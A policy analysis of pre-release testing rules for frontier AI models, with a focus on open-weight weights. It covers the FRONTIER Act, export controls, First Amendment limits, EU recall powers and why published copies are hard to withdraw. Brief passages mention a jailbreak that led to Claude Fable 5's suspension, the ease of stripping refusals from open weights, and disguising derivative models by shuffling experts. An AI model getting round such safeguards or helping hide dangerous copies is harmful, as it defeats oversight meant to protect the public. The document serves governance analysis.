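The lightest testing rule is a duty to test and report. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer must publish its report on a new frontier model by the time it deploys the model. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A developer that publishes an alarming report on time can still release the weights. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model.

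Under the bill, an independent evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Defying such an order carries penalties of up to $10 million and ten years in prison, according to PolicyRisk. A three-day delay may not matter much for a closed model, but a developer of an open-weight model that learned of the finding could publish the weights before the order arrived.

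A waiting period gives officials more time. OpenAI's proposal for federal rules would require a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI couldn't block the model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that CAISI's capacity to keep up limits how strong such a rule can be. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million a year and wants at least $100 million. At the Alder example's invented cost of $2 million per model, $15 million would pay for seven evaluations and leave $1 million for everything else.

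Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stricter condition in September 2025. Their bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and would require developers to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, developers would have to hand over whatever the programme requested, including code, training data and weights, and could not deploy a system otherwise. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that open-source release counts as deployment. But the bill would only require developers to cooperate with the tests, so they could still release a model that got a terrible result.

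The MONITOR Act would go further by requiring government approval, so a developer couldn't publish just because a waiting period had ended without an answer from officials. Publishing without approval would break the law even if the model turned out to be harmless. A similar Senate proposal from 2023 would have required developers of models such as GPT-4 to register with an oversight body and test before deployment, according to the Office of Senator Blumenthal.

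*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft compromise that Senate negotiators were discussing in September. Under the draft, developers would have a duty to design against catastrophic risks, and the government could block certain unsafe models. A company could challenge that decision in federal court.

| Tool | Can officials stop a release? | What happens to a developer that publishes anyway |
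|---|---|---|
| Duty to test and report | Not through the report itself | Nothing if it filed the report, otherwise a fine |
| Waiting period | Only until the deadline | A penalty for publishing early |
| Compulsory participation in tests | Only if the developer doesn't cooperate | At least $1 million a day under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
| Government approval | Yes | A penalty, whether or not the model is dangerous |
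| Liability afterwards | No | Damages, if the model causes harm that victims can trace to it |

Daily fines suit violations that a company can end, such as a missing report. A developer can publish model weights in an afternoon but can't undo it. If the violation ends with the upload, the fine may be as little as $1 million, which a large company could treat as a cost of the launch. If the violation continues for as long as copies circulate, the developer can't stop the fine from growing. A rule for open-weight releases would work better with one large penalty for publishing early, and a court order blocking the release if officials learn of the plan in time.

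Some emergency powers depend on the developer still controlling the model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that a bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model. If Amazon received such an order for Ergo, it could shut the model down only on its own servers.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

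The US government has already used an export-control directive to stop access to models. The directive, issued on 12 June 2026, led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide, although the government's concern was foreign access. Sexton explains that the government issued it without a systematic evaluation, after another company found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards, and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety reviews. The government later lifted the restrictions without saying what had made the models safe, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

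Anthropic could obey the order completely because its customers had no copy of the weights. Amazon could have obeyed a similar order the day before it published Ergo's weights. After publishing them, it could only have removed the official files and closed its own service.

The reason for the order would make little sense for an open-weight model either. Refusals are so easy to remove from open-weight models that, if one jailbreak justified suspension, officials could suspend almost every such model on the day of its release.

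A similar order would have been even less effective against Kimi K3, because export controls mainly restrict what leaves the United States and Moonshot AI published the model from China. Just Security called it "puzzling" that officials considered using export controls to restrict what American companies obtain from abroad.

The June order is therefore a good precedent for stopping a release when the developer is American and hasn't yet published the model, but not for how to make that decision. Sexton doubts the government would have treated OpenAI the same way after a similar report about GPT-5.5, and a developer can't plan a release around a phone call between executives and officials.

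### What US law lets the government forbid

Export-control regulations generally don't apply to unclassified software and technology that is already "published", which includes files anyone can download and pass on. A January 2025 rule was the first to control model weights directly. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but left out published weights, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department said it wouldn't enforce the rule.

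The exclusion is only a regulation, so officials could change it. They have made exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a machine make gun parts. An exception for weights would probably be challenged in court.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners, but since 1988 it has protected trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and recordings. Officials can't change that limit by themselves. In 2020 two federal judges relied on it when they blocked the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. No court has decided whether model weights qualify as informational materials. If they do, a president couldn't use the Act to stop Americans from downloading Kimi K3, but might still be able to restrict paid hosting agreements. The limit doesn't apply to Congress, which passed a separate law against TikTok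 in 2024 that the Supreme Court upheld.

The constitutional limits come largely from disputes over encryption. In the 1990s the US government required approval before anyone could post strong encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued to publish a program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that source code was speech and that the approval system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a restriction that stops speech before it happens. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the case ended without a final ruling on the question.

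Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code but that judges can weigh what the code does against national security. In 2001 a third court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but still let a judge forbid a website from posting it, because the ban targeted what the program did. The government would probably rely on that case to defend a testing rule.

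In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. A court might well stop the release of a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but it would need persuasive evidence, and the argument for an order would weaken once someone else released an equally capable model.

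Courts have not decided several questions about weights:

- **Are weights speech at all?** Programmers write source code and read it to learn from one another. Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, and nobody can read ideas from them directly. But researchers do publish and study weights, and courts have protected computer files that people can't easily read.
- **Does a testing rule restrict speech or function?** A cyber test measures whether a model can break into a network, which looks like function. A biology test often scores written answers, which look more like speech.
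- **What procedure must an approval system follow?** In a 1965 film censorship case the Supreme Court required censors to act quickly and to go to court themselves if they wanted to ban a film. If the same standard applied to weights, the Senate draft could have trouble, because it leaves the developer to sue.
- **Who can object when the developer is foreign?** The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Americans who want to receive the model might, since in 1965 the Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office for foreign communist propaganda before they could have it.

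A duty to test and report is much safer legally than a power to forbid publication, but it could still fail in court. In 2024 an appeals court ruled that California probably couldn't force social media companies to report on some of their content policies. A short waiting period with a firm deadline carries a legal risk between those two. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would be the most vulnerable to legal challenge, particularly if officials had no deadline for deciding.

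### A developer with no local office

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what it did with Italian users' personal data. DeepSeek answered that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek's models.

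Suppose DeepSeek has no US office or staff when it finishes a model covered by a US testing rule. An American court could probably hear a case against DeepSeek if it sold its service to American customers. The court's authority would be less certain if the company only posted free files that Americans downloaded. Delivering the court papers through official Chinese channels could take months, and Chinese courts would be very unlikely to enforce an American regulatory fine.

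European regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company with no office in the EU, more than €90 million in total, and have struggled to collect the money. A US agency has ways to put pressure on DeepSeek besides fines.

The government could make access to the American market conditional on testing. For example, it could forbid DeepSeek to sell its service to Americans, and forbid American companies to offer its model, until the model passed the tests. MacCarthy thinks the US gives away leverage over China by exempting open-weight models from its review. But this leverage is weakest over developers with the most permissive licences. DeepSeek's MIT licence lets American hosts sell access to V4 without paying DeepSeek, so it has less to lose than Moonshot AI, whose licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosts to negotiate an agreement.

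The EU requires foreign developers of models with systemic risk to appoint a representative in the EU who keeps their documents and answers regulators' questions. But the representative doesn't control the weights and can resign if the developer ignores the rules. A developer that earns nothing in Europe might not appoint one.

The FRONTIER Act would create a public register of large frontier developers and make them tell the government who owns them, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Knowing the owners would help officials find a developer's assets, but a company in Hangzhou that ignored the testing rule would probably ignore the register too.

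The US government could try to seize any money that DeepSeek holds in American banks or is owed by American customers. If the rule carried criminal penalties, DeepSeek's executives might also have to avoid countries that extradite people to the United States. Canada arrested Huawei's chief financial officer in 2018 at American request, and China detained two Canadians days later. A government is unlikely to risk a similar dispute over a missing test report.

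A testing rule could apply to a developer's large American customers, because regulators can enforce it on a bank or an airline much more easily than on DeepSeek. If those customers could use only tested models, some would ask DeepSeek for a test result or pay for a test themselves. This works best when the developer wants the money or prestige those customers bring, and it would not stop criminals from using untested models.

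American rules already limit Chinese developers' access to advanced chips. The US government could let these developers rent chips on the condition that they test their models before release. This would bind a developer such as DeepSeek before it trained a model, but only if the US were willing to sell it valuable access, and current policy is moving away from that.

Nearly all of this pressure works by threatening DeepSeek with losses after it publishes. That may be enough to deter a company that plans to sell its next model abroad, but it won't stop one that wants to embarrass its American rivals or has orders from its own government. The best opportunity comes when a foreign developer offers a model as a service first, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3 for 11 days. Evaluators can then test the model and ask for a delay, though Moonshot AI could have refused such a request.

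### Does testing have to be international?

MacCarthy argues that the main obstacle to enforcement is that some companies and computers are outside American jurisdiction, and that the solution is cooperation with other countries, particularly China. A stronger version of this argument is that national testing rules are pointless, because developers in one country without a rule can supply weights to everyone else.

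National rules can still reduce the risk. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance per year of publishing a model that would have failed a good test. The chance that at least one does so is about 41%. A rule that reliably stopped four of them would reduce it to 10%. If the fifth developer was careless and had a 30% chance, the rule would reduce the total from about 54% to 30%. (These numbers are invented, and they assume that the developers' chances are independent.)

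The United States can't easily reach the developers of most of the best open-weight models. An American rule without China's participation would cover Amazon and Meta but miss Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model that AISI has tested. The rule would still let the government test American models before release and warn defenders about foreign ones, but it wouldn't keep the most capable weights off the internet.

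An agreement between the American and Chinese governments alone would cover nearly all models near the frontier, because few companies can currently train them and most of those companies are American or Chinese. That could change as training gets cheaper.

Neither government would be likely to share its companies' unreleased weights or its most sensitive tests with the other. Each could instead test its own developers' models by an agreed method. An evaluator could publish a digital fingerprint of the files it tested, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight. After release, anyone could check that the published files were the ones the evaluator had approved, and the other government could run its own tests on them. Cheating would therefore be easier to detect than with closed models. The governments would find it harder to agree on what counts as a failure.

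Just Security favors a neutral international agency whose assessments every government would accept, and wants China to help design it. The idea has attracted some wider interest. Newsroom America reports that 22 countries were seeking a global AI oversight body in September, and Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that technology executives urged the United Nations that month to act. But CSIS finds that international meetings on AI have moved away from safety towards investment, adoption and national independence in technology.

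The US and China were due to begin talks on AI safety in September. MacCarthy was optimistic about narrow, technical cooperation because the two countries already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres. It isn't clear what the talks achieved, and by early December they seem to have produced no agreement on testing models before release. The timing was poor because US security agencies accused six Chinese developers of large-scale distillation on 8 September.

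On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. His office said the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks could include testing before release, but the compact is still only a proposal, and the announcement doesn't commit any country to such testing.

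The G20 includes the United States, China, France and the EU, so its members have authority over Amazon, Moonshot AI and Mistral. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations aren't binding, so each government would still have to pass its own testing rule. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, so Britain may not have such a rule when it asks other countries to agree to one.

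## What can still be enforced once the weights are public?

Even if every G20 country adopted a testing rule, some dangerous models would get through, because evaluators miss things and attackers find new methods after a release. Suppose an American developer tests Rowan, an invented model of the same size and design as Kimi K3, and publishes it after it passes, under a licence that lets anyone copy it. Thirty days later, researchers discover a cheap way to train it that takes it far over the limit for helping people make biological weapons, and officials want it withdrawn.

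### Where the copies are on day 30

Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes. Downloading them takes about three and a half hours on a one-gigabit connection and about a day and a half on a 100-megabit home connection. Thirty days is plenty of time for anyone who wants a copy of Rowan. Hugging Face may not be the only official source. Moonshot AI's page for Kimi K3 also links to ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models.

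| Where Rowan is | Who could act, and how | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | Officials order the developer to switch it off | Nothing |
| The main repository | The developer or Hugging Face deletes the files | Every copy already downloaded |
| Mirrors (copies that other people have uploaded) | Each website deletes the copies it finds | Foreign websites and file-sharing networks |
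| Cloud hosts that sell access | The host stops offering the model | Hosts in other countries |
| Rented servers | The cloud company closes the account, if it learns what the customer is running | Customers nobody notices |
| Businesses' own servers | Regulators and customers press the business to stop | Backups, and businesses that keep quiet |
| Private machines | Police search them, if they have a suspect and a warrant | Nearly all of them |
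| Derivative models | Repositories delete the ones they recognise | Versions that someone has disguised or never uploaded |

Switching off the developer's service would have limited effect, because other hosts can run the model without the developer's help. On the day Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, Willison found seven providers already selling access to it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, and most charged the same price as Moonshot AI. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how one small host offered the model that day without a partnership deal.

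Businesses would be easier to deal with. Dell lists a server that a company can use to run Kimi K3 in its own building. A bank that had bought one to run Rowan would probably stop using the model as soon as its lawyers heard about the danger. Someone who had downloaded Rowan to make a weapon would ignore the news, or learn from it which model to use.

### How large a computer Rowan needs

A copy on a disk does nothing until someone loads it into a computer's memory. Each of Rowan's 2.8 trillion weights takes up 4 bits, or half a byte:

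2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes = 1.4 terabytes

A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, or 141 per chip, so Rowan doesn't fit. The real files are larger than this estimate. Spheron, which rents out chips, says Kimi K3 is 1,561 gigabytes. The 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for each small group of weights, and Moonshot AI kept some parts of the model at higher precision.

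| Machine | Memory | Full model (1,561 GB) | Smallest Unsloth version (594 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H200 chips | 1,128 GB | No | Yes |
| Eight B200 chips | 1,536 GB | No, by 25 GB | Yes |
| Sixteen H200 chips in two servers | 2,256 GB | Yes | Yes |
| Eight B300 chips | 2,304 GB | Yes | Yes |
| Mac Studio linked to a second device | About 640 GB | No | Yes, but slowly |

Running a model also takes memory for the text it is working on. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, free software for running models, says Kimi K3 "can barely fit" on one server with eight B300 chips and recommends two servers for H200 chips.

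Very few people own such machines, so most users of the full model have to rent one from a cloud company. Hyperstack, one such company, ran Kimi K3 for $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day. A criminal group could afford that, but it would have to open an account and pay the bill, which would leave records that investigators could later obtain.

Officials can shut down hosted access to Rowan much more thoroughly than private use of it on rented machines. A company that sells access to Rowan knows which model it is running and can read the requests, while a company that rents out a bare server sees only that a customer is using its chips. Lambda, for example, publishes instructions for running Kimi K3 on 16 rented chips. It could refuse to help customers run Rowan, but a customer who had already downloaded the files could upload them in encrypted form without telling Lambda what they were.

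### Smaller versions

The full model's size is less of an obstacle than it looks because people can compress it. Unsloth reduced Kimi K3 to 594 gigabytes by storing it at an average of about 1.7 bits per weight. That version picks the same next token as the original about 79% of the time, and a larger version of 861 gigabytes does so about 90% of the time. A different token may work equally well, but an agent attacking a network makes thousands of choices in a row, and small errors could add up. Unsloth's figures don't measure how well the compressed versions hack or troubleshoot laboratory work.

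qtum's *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, from another volunteer, offers two compressed versions that run on one server with eight older H100 chips and two terabytes of ordinary memory. Atomic Chat's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* is more discouraging. Its smallest version takes about 540 gigabytes, which is still more than the 512 gigabytes in a very well-equipped desktop computer. Unsloth's answer is to link a Mac Studio to a second device with 128 gigabytes, which would be within reach of a determined hobbyist.

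Having only a slow private machine is a serious handicap for a hacker whose agent needs thousands of steps, but it matters much less to someone who can wait overnight to learn why a virus culture failed. Control over cloud hosts would therefore do more to prevent cyberattacks than to reduce the biological risk that makes officials want Rowan removed.

A distilled model can be smaller still. In January 2025 DeepSeek published six small models that it had trained on answers from its much larger R1. A model with 30 billion weights trained on Rowan's answers would take up about 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight and run on a single good graphics card. It would be much less capable than Rowan in general, but it might keep the one ability officials were worried about. An evaluator could check for that ability by testing compressed and distilled versions before the release, when the results could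 still influence the decision to publish.

### Whom could an American emergency order bind?

The FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan lists as pending in a House committee, has the most detailed emergency power of the current American proposals. Under the July text, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict "a frontier developer's development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could take effect without warning in an urgent case and last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it.

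The Secretary can issue an order only for models above the bill's compute threshold. Kimi K3 is probably well below it, although Moonshot AI's figure of 104 billion active parameters raises the earlier estimate of the model's compute to about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Suppose that Rowan's developer used four times that amount, which puts Rowan above the threshold.

The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them in the restricted activity. That wording closely follows the rule for federal court injunctions, which courts have long read to exclude people who act independently. In 2010, for example, a federal appeals court refused to make a complaints website delete posts that a judge had ordered their authors to remove, because the website had only left them up.

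If courts read the bill the same way, a cloud company that hosted Rowan under an agreement with the developer would probably be bound by the order. Hugging Face might also be bound because it distributes the official files, though the developer could delete those itself. A host with no such agreement, like Umans, would have a good argument that it was acting independently. A stranger who uploaded a mirror before the order would almost certainly not be bound.

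The list of models is much broader than the list of people. According to the U.S. House of Representatives text, an order automatically extends to versions that are fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. It also extends to models trained largely on Rowan's outputs after the order takes effect, so it would not cover a model distilled from Rowan on day 20 unless the Secretary named that model. If a stranger fine-tunes Rowan, the order covers the new model but does not bind the stranger.

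The bill could also make an order hard to maintain. The Secretary must lift the order if the developer's deployment would no longer pose an imminent catastrophic risk. Rowan's developer could argue that, with so many mirrors already online, one more official copy makes no difference. The bill doesn't say whether the Secretary should count copies that the developer can't control.

Under another clause, federal officials can limit a frontier developer's deployment because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. An independent host's service isn't the developer's deployment, so officials could still use other laws against the host. But it is unclear which law they would use, because export controls and emergency economic powers have exceptions for published material.

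Congress could fill this gap by letting the Secretary order any company to stop distributing a named model, or selling access to it, once the company receives notice. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 imposes a similar duty on online platforms, which have 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent. A law against distributing weights would face a harder constitutional challenge, but it would at least target the companies that hold the copies.

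### The EU's power to recall a model

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce the model's risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for finished AI systems. Withdrawing a system stops further supply, and recalling it means getting it back from the people who have it or disabling it. The Act doesn't define recall for published weights, which anyone can copy.

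A developer can't recall public weights the way a carmaker recalls faulty brakes, which works because each car has only one set and the owner wants working ones. Rowan's developer could delete the official files, publish a warning and ask people to erase their copies, but it couldn't make them do so or check whether they had. The Commission could reasonably fine the developer for refusing to take these steps, but not for failing to retrieve copies held by strangers.

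The recall power applies only to providers, so it couldn't be used against someone who only removes Rowan's refusals. National authorities have separate powers over AI systems and the businesses that supply or use them, so they could act against a company whose chatbot ran on Rowan.

The law is less clear about repositories. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service can lose its protection from liability if it knows it is storing illegal content and doesn't act promptly. Nobody has established that a mirror of Rowan would become illegal content just because the Commission had told the original developer to withdraw the model. EU law therefore deals with businesses better than the FRONTIER Act would, but it gives officials little more certainty about strangers' copies.

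### What happens when someone removes a model

Repositories and cloud companies can act without waiting for a law. Hugging Face can delete a model, block downloads, or make people request access. Cloud companies can stop offering a model and close the accounts of customers who break their terms. They can take these steps within hours, and most American companies would probably cooperate if officials showed them good evidence about Rowan.

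In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and took it down within about a day because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded it under a permissive licence, and copies soon reappeared on Hugging Face. Commercial hosts sold access to the largest model long afterwards. Websites had little reason to delete the copies because nobody had shown that WizardLM-2 was dangerous, but the episode illustrates how little a developer can do alone to withdraw a model after releasing it.

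In 2022, Hugging Face itself restricted access to GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive message board. It then blocked downloads, after people had downloaded the model more than a thousand times, but copies remained available elsewhere. There are no good figures for how many people gave up looking for either model, which is what officials would most want to know. Casper and colleagues accept that ending a service can make a model much less accessible, but they know of no reliable way to stop people using and sharing existing copies.

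### Recognising a copy that someone has changed

Repositories can easily find exact copies by comparing every upload with the digital fingerprints of Rowan's files (Kimi K3 has 96). But this doesn't work for copies that someone has fine-tuned or compressed.

Honest users usually label their derivative models. Atomic Chat, for example, names Kimi K3 on its page as the source of its compressed files. If Rowan became illegal, people who wanted to keep sharing it would leave the label off.

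The structure of the model is harder to hide. Kimi K3 has 93 layers and 896 experts, the interchangeable modules from which it selects 16 for each token. Fine-tuning and compression normally don't change those numbers. A repository could search for uploads with the same structure and then compare their weights with Rowan's. Models trained separately start from different random numbers, so their corresponding weights have almost no correlation. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights remain very strongly correlated with the original's.

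Someone could hide the resemblance by shuffling the order of the experts, which doesn't affect the model's answers if the part that chooses between them is rearranged to match. Researchers have developed comparisons that work despite this shuffling. These comparisons would work less well if someone had also deleted many of the experts. Comparing weights wouldn't help with a distilled model, because its weights have no direct relation to Rowan's.

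False alarms are another difficulty. A test that wrongly flagged one model in 10,000 would flag about 200 by mistake on a site as large as Hugging Face. Searching by shape first would prevent most of these errors, and a person could check the remaining flagged models before deleting anything.

None of this works on a hosted service that keeps its weights private. Investigators would have to send the service questions that Rowan answers unusually and look for similar answers, which could also come from a model trained on Rowan's outputs. A developer could make this easier by training a model to respond distinctively to a secret phrase, although later fine-tuning might erase the response. A testing rule could require developers to register such a phrase, along with the files' fingerprints, before release. Casper and colleagues still list tracing open-weight models as an unsolved technical problem.

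### Would a ban stop only lawful users?

Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI, thinks a ban on published weights would be useless. He writes that a US ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers", while criminals abroad would download the files anyway. MacCarthy replies that people make the same objection to gun control, yet governments have banned guns "to the great improvement of public safety". He adds that the law also forbids copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, although some people still break it. He argues that a ban would drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary users would find them much less attractive.

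Officials can't reduce the supply of public weights by seizing a copy or closing the company that made them, as they can with guns. The files for a printable gun are a closer comparison. In 2013 the US State Department told the company Defense Distributed to take such a file off its website, but people had already downloaded it about 100,000 times in two days, and other websites kept it available. The computers that run the full version of Rowan are more like guns, since they are expensive and scarce, and officials can find them.

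Copyright enforcement is a better comparison because people can copy films as perfectly as weights. Economists who studied British blocks on piracy websites found that blocking one large site had little effect, but blocking dozens together moved some users to legal services. That suggests officials should approach all the main repositories and hosts at once. A film studio benefits whenever a pirate becomes a paying customer, but someone planning an attack with Rowan won't settle for a legal alternative that refuses to help. Studios also search for illegal copies of their own films, whereas a developer that has given everyone permission to copy Rowan has no obvious copyright claim to enforce.

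The closest comparison to enforcement against public weights is enforcement against child sexual abuse material. Companies recognise known images by their digital fingerprints, even after small changes, and nearly every country helps to remove them. But unlike model weights, these images have no legitimate users, and each copy removed spares the victim some harm, whereas a single surviving copy of Rowan might be enough for a disaster. China and other countries might also see no reason to ban Rowan. The two subjects overlap, since Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse images. In 2025 British ministers proposed making it a crime to possess AI models designed for that purpose, which is a rare proposal to punish people for having the weights.

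MacCarthy overstates how much attackers depend on companies that American law can reach. Attackers can get the model's files from foreign websites or from each other, and run a compressed version at home. Peng wrongly treats everyone who might misuse a model as equally determined. Many people who would type a request into a website won't rent a cluster of chips or assemble a machine with 610 gigabytes of memory.

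How much a ban would help depends on which people it deters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people would try to misuse Rowan if it were easy to find, and that a ban deterred 900 of them. If everyone was equally likely to succeed, the risk would fall by 90%. If each of the remaining 100 was 20 times as likely to succeed as each of the 900 deterred, it would fall by only about 31%. Less skilled attackers probably account for a larger share of the harm in cybercrime than in biology, where the work that remains after the model has answered is difficult. MacCarthy's argument is therefore stronger for a model that is good at hacking than for Rowan.

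A ban on a hacking model would also take it away from defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 after its break-in. Officials could reduce that harm by exempting vetted security teams. The FRONTIER Act would allow this, since an order can apply to particular people or purposes.

The benefits of a ban would also shrink as new models came out. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of Kimi K3's successor on 5 November, 101 days after Kimi K3's weights became public. If another developer published Rowan's equal on the same schedule, a ban that began on day 30 would have about ten weeks to make a difference. Officials could use that time to warn hospitals and tighten the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which Petropoulos and colleagues recommend in any case. Those precautions would work against people who already had Rowan and against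 its successors.
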